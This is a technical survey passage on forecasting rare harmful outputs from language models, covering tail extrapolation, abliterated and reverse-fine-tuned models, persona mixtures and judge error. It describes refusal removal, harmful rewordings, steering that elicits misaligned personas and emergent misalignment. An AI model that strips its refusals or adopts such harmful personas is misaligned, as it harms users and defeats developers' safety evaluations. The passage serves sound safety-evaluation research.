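A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote the queries, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest forecasts spanned almost three orders of magnitude. The table compares the average error, in orders of magnitude, with that of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

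| Forecast | Fitted tail | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the target text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target text, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and this rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to make forecasts for 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. The results in the last row look much better partly because each question offers only two answers, so the highest probabilities have little room to vary.

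### The target text as a stand-in for harm

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence of harmful information per substance and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. One pass through the model gives this probability, however small, so they could check forecasts against exact values. But the probability of any harmful answer can be far higher, because it also includes other sentences, such as one with the same content in a different order.

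They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. An answer counted if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, a frequency based on 500 answers is either zero or at least 0.2%, so this more realistic test covers only fairly common failures.

Angell and colleagues replace the stand-in with harm probabilities estimated by importance sampling from a steered model. Their queries are the Grok-3 rewordings described earlier, 25 for each request and 7,725 in all. Rewording sometimes changes the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. Under the most harmful rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate rose from $9.3\times10^{-7}$ to 0.19 for Phi-4 and from $1.3\times10^{-7}$ to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B.

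Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such shifts, but direct sampling confirms that many are real. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who evaluates one wording per request therefore learns little about the worst wording users will try.

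To predict that worst case, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

They took $F$ directly from the evaluation set and report that the predictions were reliable at different thresholds. This task is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. With 25 rewordings per request, nearly every request had rewordings in both sets, so almost all the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

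Angell and colleagues also fitted no tail, so their method cannot predict a query worse than the worst one in the evaluation set. If only one of about 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries will exceed it is about 90%. If $\tau$ is slightly above that query's probability, the prediction is zero. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. This would combine a realistic measure of harm with extrapolation beyond the worst evaluation query.

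### Forecasts on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the fitted tail to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The behavior was starting the reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to predict the worst case among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but the error is still large for a deployment only eight times the size of the evaluation.

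They divide the forecast error into three main parts:

- Noise from having only a few high scores. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, this part tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.
- Curvature of the tail. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.
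- A rare kind of query that is missing from the evaluation set. This makes the forecast too low, sometimes by a very large factor.

The last of these probably explains some of the difference between the two sets of results. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance from a single instruction, so a few hundred of them are likely to resemble the rest, while real prompts are more varied.

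### From a model that fails often to one that rarely does

A forecast across queries still needs the probability for each evaluation query. Pernice and Aranguri estimate that probability for a single prompt by extrapolating across models, in the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. Their target model is Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model that fails often is an "abliterated" version of it, from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At every token, they mix the two models' logits:

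$$\text{logits}_\alpha = \alpha\,\text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_{\text{abliterated}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the abliterated model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the original. Goodfire, where Aranguri works, had earlier used similar arithmetic to exaggerate the effects of post-training and reveal rare behaviors, but did not estimate their rates.

The procedure starts near the original model and moves towards the abliterated one in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 samples per step, until at least half the answers comply with the harmful request. It then moves back, drawing up to 100 samples per step, and stops when a step yields no compliant answers. The estimate comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates and extending it to $\alpha = 1$.

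Pernice and Aranguri evaluated this on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They took the requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times out of 100 and tested whether the estimates could distinguish those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. Their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. It also beat importance sampling, although the version of importance sampling they tested drew from the fully abliterated model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the proposal close to the target.

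Pernice and Aranguri measured success by the chance that a request from the "at least once" group gets a higher estimate than one from the other group. This depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too high. Apart from plots for individual requests, the post gives no error for the probabilities themselves. Pernice and Aranguri also warn that the straight line is an empirical observation that may not hold in other settings.

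### Getting the slope from one batch

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report the error in their probability estimates. They start from a base model and a version fine-tuned to fail less, then reverse the change that fine-tuning made to token probabilities until failures are common. On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at $\alpha = -1$, the base model is at 0, and larger values continue the reversal past the base model. In the main example, the base model is Qwen3-8B, and the failure is code that compares two secret tokens in a way that could leak information through its running time.

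Their method samples at a single point on the path. The failure rate there gives the height of the line, and the sampled failures also give its slope, through the identity

$$\frac{d\ln P}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_\alpha(y)\;\middle|\; y \in E\,\right], \qquad G_\alpha(y) = \frac{\partial \ln p_\alpha(y\mid x)}{\partial \alpha}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the event and $G$ is the rate at which a particular output's log-probability changes along the path. Both models' token probabilities determine $G$ exactly, so the slope is the average of $G$ over the failures in the batch. To choose the point, the method measures the KL divergence from the base model along the path, which doesn't require judging outputs. The divergence levels off as the failure rate approaches 100%, and the method picks a point before it does.

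Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of reference values from direct sampling, for probabilities down to about $10^{-5}$. Each estimate took up to about 1,000 judged samples. Importance sampling from the same batch was more accurate when failures took a single form. When they took several, it made some large errors that extrapolation avoided. The method could suit a model that is only pretrained, which has no refusals to remove. A developer could fine-tune the model to be safer and then reverse that change, since the method also estimates the base model's failure rate.

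Nothing in the mathematics makes the line straight, as Reichherzer and colleagues point out. Differentiating the identity again gives

$$\frac{d^2\ln P}{d\alpha^2} = \mathrm{Var}\left[G_\alpha \mid E\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial G_\alpha}{\partial\alpha}\;\middle|\; E\right].$$

The variance is never negative and, on this kind of path, the other term is never positive. The curve is straight only where the two terms cancel. If failures come in several forms that respond differently to the change in the model, the variance is large and the curve tends to bend upwards, so a straight line extrapolated from where failures are common underestimates their probability where they are rare.

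### How far a small error in slope travels

Suppose the compliance rate on a path like Pernice and Aranguri's falls by a factor of ten for each 0.1 increase in $\alpha$, and is $10^{-6}$ for the original model. With 100 samples at each value of $\alpha$, a typical run might produce 32 compliant answers at $\alpha = 0.45$, 10 at 0.50 and 3 at 0.55. At 0.60 the true rate is 1%, so the number of compliant answers could easily be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

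| Compliant answers at $\alpha = 0.60$ | Chance of this count | Fitted slope (orders of magnitude per unit of $\alpha$) | Estimate for the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fit omits this step) | 37% | −10.3 | $7\times10^{-7}$ |
| 1 | 37% | −10.1 | $9\times10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | 18% | −8.3 | $8\times10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 6% | −7.2 | $3\times10^{-5}$ |

One additional compliant answer changes the slope by 18% and the estimate by a factor of nearly nine. The large errors in this table are all overestimates, because the procedure omits steps with no compliant answers, which would otherwise lower the line. In general, an error of $\delta$ in the slope of $\ln P$, extended over a distance $d$, multiplies the estimate by $e^{\delta d}$. Reichherzer and colleagues' main example extends the line over 5.5 units, from $\alpha = 4.5$ to the fine-tuned model. If the failure rate fell from 12% to $10^{-5}$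 over that distance, a 12% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of three.

The same calculation works across queries. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a target probability $p$ above $10^{-12}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-9}$. Then $-\ln p$ falls by 25% with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, and the forecast for the highest probability among a million queries is $1.6\times10^{-4}$. The ten queries above $10^{-12}$ determine this rate of decline only to within about a third, even if the tail of the scores is exactly exponential. A rate one third lower gives a forecast of $9\times10^{-6}$, and a rate one third higher gives $1.4\times10^{-3}$.

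These forecasts differ by a factor of about 160. With a KL budget of one nat, this difference moves the limit on the policy's harm rate for the worst prompt only from 12% to 24%. With a cap on probability ratios, the limit would move by the full factor of 160.

### A break beyond the fitted range

More samples reduce random error in the slope, but a change in behavior beyond the fitted range does not show up in the fit. In the example with a million queries, suppose one query in 100,000 uses a phrasing on which the model misbehaves half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing this phrasing. If it does, the points would lie on the same line and the forecast would still be $1.6\times10^{-4}$, but the million deployment queries would include about ten that each have a 0.5 probability of causing misbehavior.

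Extrapolation across models can fail in a similar way. Suppose Qwen 3 4B gives direct harmful answers with probability $10^{-6}$ and harmful stories with probability $10^{-4}$, and that removing refusals makes only the direct answers more common. At the steps where compliance is 1% or more, the stories are too rare to affect the fitted line, so extrapolating it gives an estimate of about $10^{-6}$, which is about a hundred times too low.

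Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can predict the scores of rare inputs from those of common inputs when the two are nearly unrelated. They propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. The training repeatedly splits a set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and uses the forecast error as the loss. They tested this on a small model that had to keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a typical evaluation set of 44 prompts included none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the method requires examples of the rare kind of input, and because it changes the model, the improved forecast applies only to the trained model.

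## Dividing the model's outputs by persona

A fitted curve can miss a rare kind of output because the common outputs contain no sign of it. An alternative is to list the kinds in advance and estimate each one separately, and personas are a natural way to make this list. Pretraining text includes the words of experts, students, fraudsters and fictional villains. A model that can imitate all of them presumably produces most of its harmful outputs while imitating a few of them.

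### The sum over personas

Suppose that every output comes from exactly one persona $z$. For a prompt $x$, the law of total probability then gives

$$p(E\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(E\mid x,z).$$

The weight $P(z\mid x)$ is the share of outputs that come from persona $z$, and $P(E\mid x,z)$ is the rate of the event among those outputs. In this invented example, nearly all the harm comes from the persona that appears least often.

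| Persona | Weight | Event rate within the persona | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | $10^{-9}$ | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ |
| Careless | 0.01 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Malicious | 0.001 | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-5}$ |

The total probability is about $1.01\times10^{-5}$, and the malicious persona accounts for 99% of it. Testing only the ordinary persona would give an estimate 10,000 times too low.

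If a tester knew each persona's weight and could sample from each persona separately, 10,000 outputs per persona would be enough to estimate the total probability with a relative standard error of about 11%. Direct sampling would need about 8.5 million outputs for the same accuracy, because only one output in a thousand would come from the malicious persona.

Any error in the weights makes the estimate wrong. If the malicious persona's true weight is 0.003, the true total is $3.0\times10^{-5}$, and no amount of sampling within the personas would reveal the mistake. Omitting a persona can cause a larger error, since an omitted persona with weight $\varepsilon$ can add up to $\varepsilon$ to the true total. If its weight is $10^{-4}$ and it always produces harmful outputs, the true probability is eleven times the estimate.

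The ordinary persona's contribution is also hard to bound, even though it is almost zero. If 10,000 of its outputs contain no harm, its event rate could be as high as $3\times10^{-4}$, which would make its contribution thirty times the whole estimate. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the estimate takes about three million outputs, which eliminates most of the reduction in sample size compared with direct sampling.

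The weights also depend on the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyze a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, in which a prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$P(z\mid x)=\frac{P(z)\,P(x\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}P(z')\,P(x\mid z')}.$$

If a prompt is 50 times as likely in the malicious persona's text as in anyone else's, that persona's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.048, and the probability of harm rises to about $5\times10^{-4}$. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any ill-behaved component with positive weight, there is a prompt that brings it out, provided that the component stays distinguishable from the rest of the model and behaves badly after every prompt. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of one over the weight. For Llama 2 13B, which is only pretrained, they estimate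 that each sentence in the ill-behaved style raises the log-odds of the ill-behaved component by 1 to 2 nats. At that rate, a component with weight 0.001 would reach even odds after about four to seven sentences.

### Sampling one persona at a time

The simplest way to sample from a persona is to describe it in the prompt. A prefix that suggests a source can have a similar effect. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a 2025 paper on training with source labels, pretrained models generated 4,096 short texts with no prompt and 4,096 after the prefix "en.wikipedia.org". The texts generated after the prefix had lower average toxicity scores.

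The third option is steering, which Angell and colleagues used to build their proposals. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025), which start from a plain-language description of a trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations with and without the trait.

These methods give the event's rate within an evoked persona, and that rate alone implies nothing about the reference model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report such a rate in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, told them to answer as an AI assistant, and had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents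 about well-behaved AI systems (about 1% of the training data) lowered it to 9%. The experiment shows that pretraining data strongly affects how a persona behaves. But the 45% is conditional on both the persona and the two options provided, so it is not the probability that the model would come up with the misaligned action in free text.

One way to get from the evoked persona to the reference model is to multiply by the persona's weight. The other is importance sampling. Draw a share $a_k$ of the outputs from each persona's altered model $g_k$, and compute

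$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_k a_k\,g_k(y_i\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1[y_i\in E].$$

If a prompt evokes the persona, $g_k$ is the reference model with a longer prompt, and computing the probability it assigns to a finished text takes one more pass. The formula doesn't contain $P(z)$, because the importance weights already account for it. In the example, suppose a third of the samples come from each persona and the altered models match the personas exactly. An output that only the malicious persona would write then has an importance weight of $0.001/(1/3)=0.003$. The 1% of that persona's samples that are harmful therefore contribute $\tfrac13\times0.01\times0.003=10^{-5}$ to the estimate, which is the correct value.

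This version is unbiased even if the personas are arbitrary, as long as the altered models together can produce every harmful output that the reference model can. The personas only improve coverage. For instance, a proposal prompted to act as a storyteller might find harmful stories that a proposal trained on direct answers would miss. The importance weights still become very uneven over long outputs.

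Nobody appears to have published either version as an estimator of rare harm. Both are built from known methods, namely stratified sampling, importance sampling from several proposals, and persona prompting. Angell and colleagues come closest with their steered proposals, but they do not divide the output distribution into weighted personas. Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method uses weighted groups, but it forms them from activations and scores, so the groups may not match any recognizable character.

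Explicit persona mixtures exist for other purposes. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) learns input-dependent weights so that the personas' combined answers resemble a human population's. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) assumes a prior over a list of simulated personas and updates it as a new user answers questions. In both papers, the weights describe people rather than how often a model writes as each persona unprompted.

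### Are personas real components?

Mathematically, one can always write a model's distribution as a mixture. Wolf and colleagues note that one can, for example, write it as a sum over the sources of its training data, then group the sources into well-behaved and ill-behaved ones. Any other labeling would also give a valid sum. *R²A* (2026), which separates the selection of a persona from its realization, likewise calls this separation a functional decomposition that need not correspond to separate modules.

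A model may represent personas internally, and changing one of these representations may change many behaviors together. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue for a version of this view. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

Much of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. On their account, insecure code is evidence about the sort of character who is writing. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found an internal feature, which it calls a toxic persona, that can be used to strengthen or suppress the effect. Marks and colleagues point out that this feature is also active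 on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for text linked to these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

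*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the persona directions involved in emergent misalignment exist before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

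This is good evidence that the directions matter causally. But the model was already instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't establish that the directions came from pretraining. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the intervention may have prevented more than a change of persona.

The outputs may still not divide cleanly into a list of personas. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends the idea of stable regions in a space of personas, but allows that many characters a model can play have no stable profile and so would not count. A single text can also contain several characters, such as a novel's author, hero and villain, and it is unclear which of them $z$ should refer to. A persona also may not last for a whole output. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant's usual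 region of activations.

In tuned models, one persona's traits can affect another speaker's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that was about to state the result of a coin flip. Heads would lead to a probability exercise, and tails to a request for help poisoning a water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the underlying pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues remain unsure how completely personas explain the behavior of AI assistants, and they discuss the possibility that some goal-directed behavior comes from outside any persona.

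The rate of harmful answers can also fail to track how often a model adopts the persona that seems responsible for them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that sometimes identified as Hitler after fine-tuning. They identified as Hitler in 31% of cases without a system prompt, 69% when told to be funny while roleplaying, and never when told to adopt an unexpected character. Their rate of misaligned answers to other questions ranged from 3% to 19% across system prompts, with no clear pattern. The two rates come from different questions, so they need not match exactly, but one would expect them to rise and fall together if the Hitler persona produced most of the misaligned answers.

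*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studies small transformers trained on artificial sequences, each generated by one of a known set of hidden tasks, such as rolling a particular biased die. On familiar tasks, the model's activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per task, with weights that approximated the correct Bayesian probabilities, which fits the mixture picture. On new tasks, the model could often still predict well, but it used directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors. If language models do something similar, their behavior in unfamiliar situations may not be a mixture of the personas in their training data.

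An estimator can allow for such cases by adding a term for outputs that fit no listed persona. But no prompt or steering vector would evoke this remainder, so its event rate would have to come from direct sampling or another method.

### Can anyone measure the weights?

Many sets of persona weights are consistent with the same outputs. In the example, we could reassign harmless outputs that make up 0.9% of the total from the ordinary persona to the malicious one, counting them as the malicious persona's harmless behavior. The malicious persona would then have a weight of 0.01 and an event rate of $10^{-3}$. The model's distribution would be unchanged, so we couldn't tell which description is right, however much text we sampled.

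Either description gives the correct total if used consistently, but combining them can give the wrong one. A tester might measure the weight with a broad classifier that flags any hostile speaker, but measure the event rate with a prompt that evokes only the worst ones. Multiplying the weight of 0.01 by the rate of $10^{-2}$ would then give $10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high.

Defining each persona by a test on the finished text removes the ambiguity. Direct sampling can then measure the persona's weight, and takes about 100,000 outputs to reach a 10% error if the weight is 0.001. Another 10,000 outputs from the evoked persona would measure its event rate with about the same error. If the evoked persona matched the malicious one perfectly, these 110,000 outputs would give the malicious persona's contribution to within about 14%. Direct sampling alone would need about five million outputs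 to be as accurate.

Published weights mostly come from fitting a model of behavior, not from counting. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in a persona's prior probability and examples in the prompt as evidence for it. If $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ the steering strength, the log-odds of the persona are

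$$a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

They fitted the four constants to instruction-tuned models' answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The formula predicted held-out answer probabilities with a correlation of 0.98, which strongly supports treating prompts and steering as shifts in odds. The constant $b$ acts as the persona's prior log-odds, but the fit assumes that the probability of an answer typical of the persona equals the probability of the persona. This sets the event rate within the persona to 1, so the experiment cannot separate that rate from the persona's weight.

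Wolf and colleagues obtained much smaller numbers by fine-tuning a model on statements that show an undesirable trait and using the result as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. If the stand-in were a true component with no overlap with the rest, its KL divergence from the original model would equal $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the component's weight. They report divergences of 18 to 30 nats for Meta's LLaMA models, which would correspond to weights between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-13}$. But fine-tuning also changes wording and style, which can add to the divergence and make the weight look smaller than it is. They acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true components.

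Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, measured how often common topics appeared in 256,000 outputs from 16 models, using short neutral openings such as "Let's break this down." Programming made up 27.1% of the text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, literature 9.1% of the text from Llama models, and religion 4.6% of the text from DeepSeek models. Their design could be adapted to personas with some changes. With 16,000 outputs per model, a persona of weight 0.001 would appear only about 16 times. Their sampling also used a common setting that discards the least probable tokens at each step, which could remove a rare persona entirely. The models were post-trained, and the labels describe topics, not speakers.

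The most important input to the sum is how often a pretrained model produces a harmful character unprompted, and nobody appears to have published that rate. For tuned models, Nadaf's experiment gives a loose upper limit. The original Qwen model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at eight standard questions, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75% on those questions.

### Prompted and unprompted personas

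A prompt that asks for a villain specifies a character, but it also suggests that someone has requested a performance. Performed villains may announce intentions that villains in ordinary text would hide, so the event rate estimated with such a prompt could be too high for crude threats and too low for subtle deception.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that more detailed descriptions in the prompt made simulated personas less distinct from one another, in the models' activations and in their behavior. Models predicted human answers better from simple descriptions by age and gender than from detailed customer profiles. The study concerned ordinary people, not harmful characters, but it is a reason to doubt that a long description of a villain recovers the variety of villains in the pretraining data.

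Checking that the prompted outputs match the unprompted ones takes many samples. To test the malicious persona's event rate of 1%, one could collect a thousand outputs in which the persona appeared unprompted, about ten of which would be harmful. That takes a million direct samples, which give an equally good estimate without any division into personas because they contain the same ten harmful outputs. A check that needs fewer samples could compare prompted and unprompted outputs on more common features, such as tone or topic, but a match on tone would not guarantee a match on harm.

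Importance weights correct for the mismatch only in the outputs that the prompt elicits. If the prompt almost never elicits the quiet deceiver, a typical run will contain none of that persona's outputs to reweight.

### What moving to a persona costs

In the KL argument, the persona picture also suggests that a policy could use its allowed divergence by writing as the malicious persona more often. A policy that always writes as this persona has a divergence of at most $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, and a harm rate of 1%, about a thousand times the reference model's. Only one nat is enough to raise the persona's share of outputs from 0.1% to 22%, and the harm rate to about 0.2%.

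These rates are well below the worst-case harm rate of about 66% that a budget of 6.9 nats would in principle allow. But the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that ordinary fine-tuning easily shifts a model towards a broadly harmful persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that such training also damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct. In that case, the policy would no longer be a reweighting of the reference model's personas, and the 6.9-nat limit would not apply.

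When only the persona changes, the limit does not grow with the length of the output. Once the opening has established who is speaking, the reference model would continue in the same character, so later tokens add little divergence. Spread over 5,000 tokens, 6.9 nats is about 0.0014 nats per token, less than the 0.0019 that Latif and colleagues logged in their training run. A long output can therefore have a low average divergence per token even if the persona has changed completely.

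## Why an estimate is not an upper limit

A bound on the policy's harm rate is valid only if the number used for $p$ is at least as large as the true probability. The methods so far give estimates, which can be too low. Turning an estimate into an upper limit requires allowing for harmful outputs that never appeared in the samples and those that the judge mislabeled as harmless. The limit holds only for the prompts and decoding settings it covers.

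### Harm that never appears in the samples

An unbiased importance-sampling estimate can be far too low in almost every run and far too high in a few. For example, the lopsided altered model described earlier wrote many harmful direct answers but almost no harmful stories. With 1,000 samples, its estimate was one fifth of the true value in 99% of runs, so most repeated runs would agree on an estimate that was too low.

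A typical run does not reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues write that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". They illustrate this with a small artificial event that the proposal covers on only one side. Most batches miss the other side, so the measured mismatch between the two distributions is usually far below its true value. With a language model, the missing side could be a persona nobody listed or a response to a cue nobody thought to include.

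An unbiased estimate does give a lower limit. Estimates are never negative, so by Markov's inequality an estimate can be 20 times the true probability or more in at most one run in 20. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit with 95% confidence. For example, an estimate of $10^{-9}$ gives a lower limit of $5\times10^{-11}$ on $p$. No similar rule gives an upper limit, because an unbiased estimate can be close to zero in nearly every run.

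The Weighted Ensemble method has the same limitation, although it samples only from the reference model. Liu and colleagues prove that its estimate approaches a normal distribution as the number of partial responses grows, which would usually justify a confidence interval. But the theorem doesn't specify how many responses are needed, and the width of the interval depends on how much the chance of harm varies within each group. That variation has to be estimated from the same samples, so if none of them is harmful, the estimated width is zero.

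### The best guarantee without further assumptions

We can get a real upper limit by drawing each whole response from the reference model with probability $a$, and from the altered model otherwise. As noted earlier, this caps every weight at $1/a$, so standard inequalities for averages of bounded quantities give a limit equal to the estimate plus a margin for error.

The margin cannot be very small, however. Suppose the altered model never writes some part of the event, and the reference model gives that part a total probability $u$. Each draw then finds the missing part with probability $au$, and $n$ draws all miss it with probability

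$$(1-au)^n\approx e^{-aun}.$$

This equals 5% when $u$ is about $3/(an)$. An upper limit with 95% confidence therefore has to allow for roughly that much unseen harm.

A better analysis of the same samples can't avoid this. Suppose one judge counts every text in the missing part as harmless, a second counts them all as harmful, and the two agree on everything else. If none of those texts appears in the sample, both judges produce the same data, so any method gives the same limit for both. If that limit is below $u$, it is wrong for the second judge.

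Since $a$ is at most 1, the limit $3/(an)$ is never below the $3/n$ that direct sampling gives when it finds no harmful responses. Importance sampling can therefore greatly improve the estimate without improving the guaranteed limit. With half the responses drawn from the reference model, certifying that the probability is at most $10^{-9}$ would take six billion responses, twice as many as direct sampling needs.

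The token-by-token mixing of Angell and colleagues gives a much weaker guarantee, because it chooses randomly between the models again at each token. If the altered model would never write any of the $T$ tokens in some harmful response, the reference model must be chosen all $T$ times. The combined model then writes that response with only $a^T$ times its probability under the reference model, so the response's weight can be as large as $(1/a)^T$.

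The next table gives the largest probability of harm that a million samples would have a 5% chance of missing completely, assuming the altered model never writes the tokens this harm requires.

| How the million responses are drawn | Harm that could go unseen |
|---|---|
| All from the reference model | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Half of whole responses from the reference model | $6\times10^{-6}$ |
| A tenth of whole responses from the reference model | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
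| 99% reference model at each of 500 tokens | $5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 50% reference model at each of the first 10 tokens, then only the reference model | $3\times10^{-3}$ |
| 50% reference model at each of 100 tokens | no limit |

These are worst cases. If the altered model neglects only three tokens of a harmful response and is at least as likely as the reference model to write the others, mixing the two models equally at every token reduces the response's probability by at most a factor of about eight. But nobody can count the neglected tokens in a response that has never appeared.

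The effect of using a guaranteed limit instead of an estimate depends on the type of bound. With a KL budget of one nat, replacing an estimate of $10^{-9}$ with a guaranteed limit of $6\times10^{-6}$ raises the highest possible harm rate from 5.9% to about 11%. With a cap of 1,000 on probability ratios, the same replacement raises it from 0.0001% to 0.6%. The ratio cap is the only kind of bound that benefits much from a very small $p$, and the replacement removes almost all of that benefit.

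### When most of the hits are false alarms

So far, the judge has been right every time. Suppose that the true rate of harm is $10^{-6}$, and the judge flags every harmful output but also one harmless output in 10,000. The measured rate is

$$10^{-6}+10^{-4}\,(1-10^{-6})\approx1.01\times10^{-4},$$

which is about a hundred times too high. Roughly 99% of the flagged outputs are harmless. False alarms alone do not invalidate an upper limit, since they only make it looser. But with this judge, even unlimited sampling cannot bring the limit below $10^{-4}$ unless someone corrects for the errors.

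False alarms also affect importance sampling unpredictably. Suppose an altered model writes harmful outputs half the time and harmless ones otherwise. A harmless output has a weight of about 2, because the altered model writes it half as often as the reference model does. In a run of 1,000 samples, the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging one of the roughly 500 harmless outputs. That mistake adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is two thousand times the true rate. In the other 95% of runs, the estimate is close to the true rate of $10^{-6}$. The importance sampling estimate would therefore usually differ from that of a long direct run by a factor of a hundred, even if the altered model covered every kind of real harm.

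*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for known error rates with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If $m$ is the measured rate, $s$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, the corrected rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

Both $s$ and $f$ have to be estimated from a calibration set with reliable labels. The correction works well for common events, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If $f$ is really $10^{-4}$ but calibration gives $0.9\times10^{-4}$, the corrected rate is $1.1\times10^{-5}$, eleven times too high. If calibration gives $1.1\times10^{-4}$, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating $f$ to within about 10% takes a million labeled harmless outputs, and estimating the true rate to within 10% would take about ten billion.

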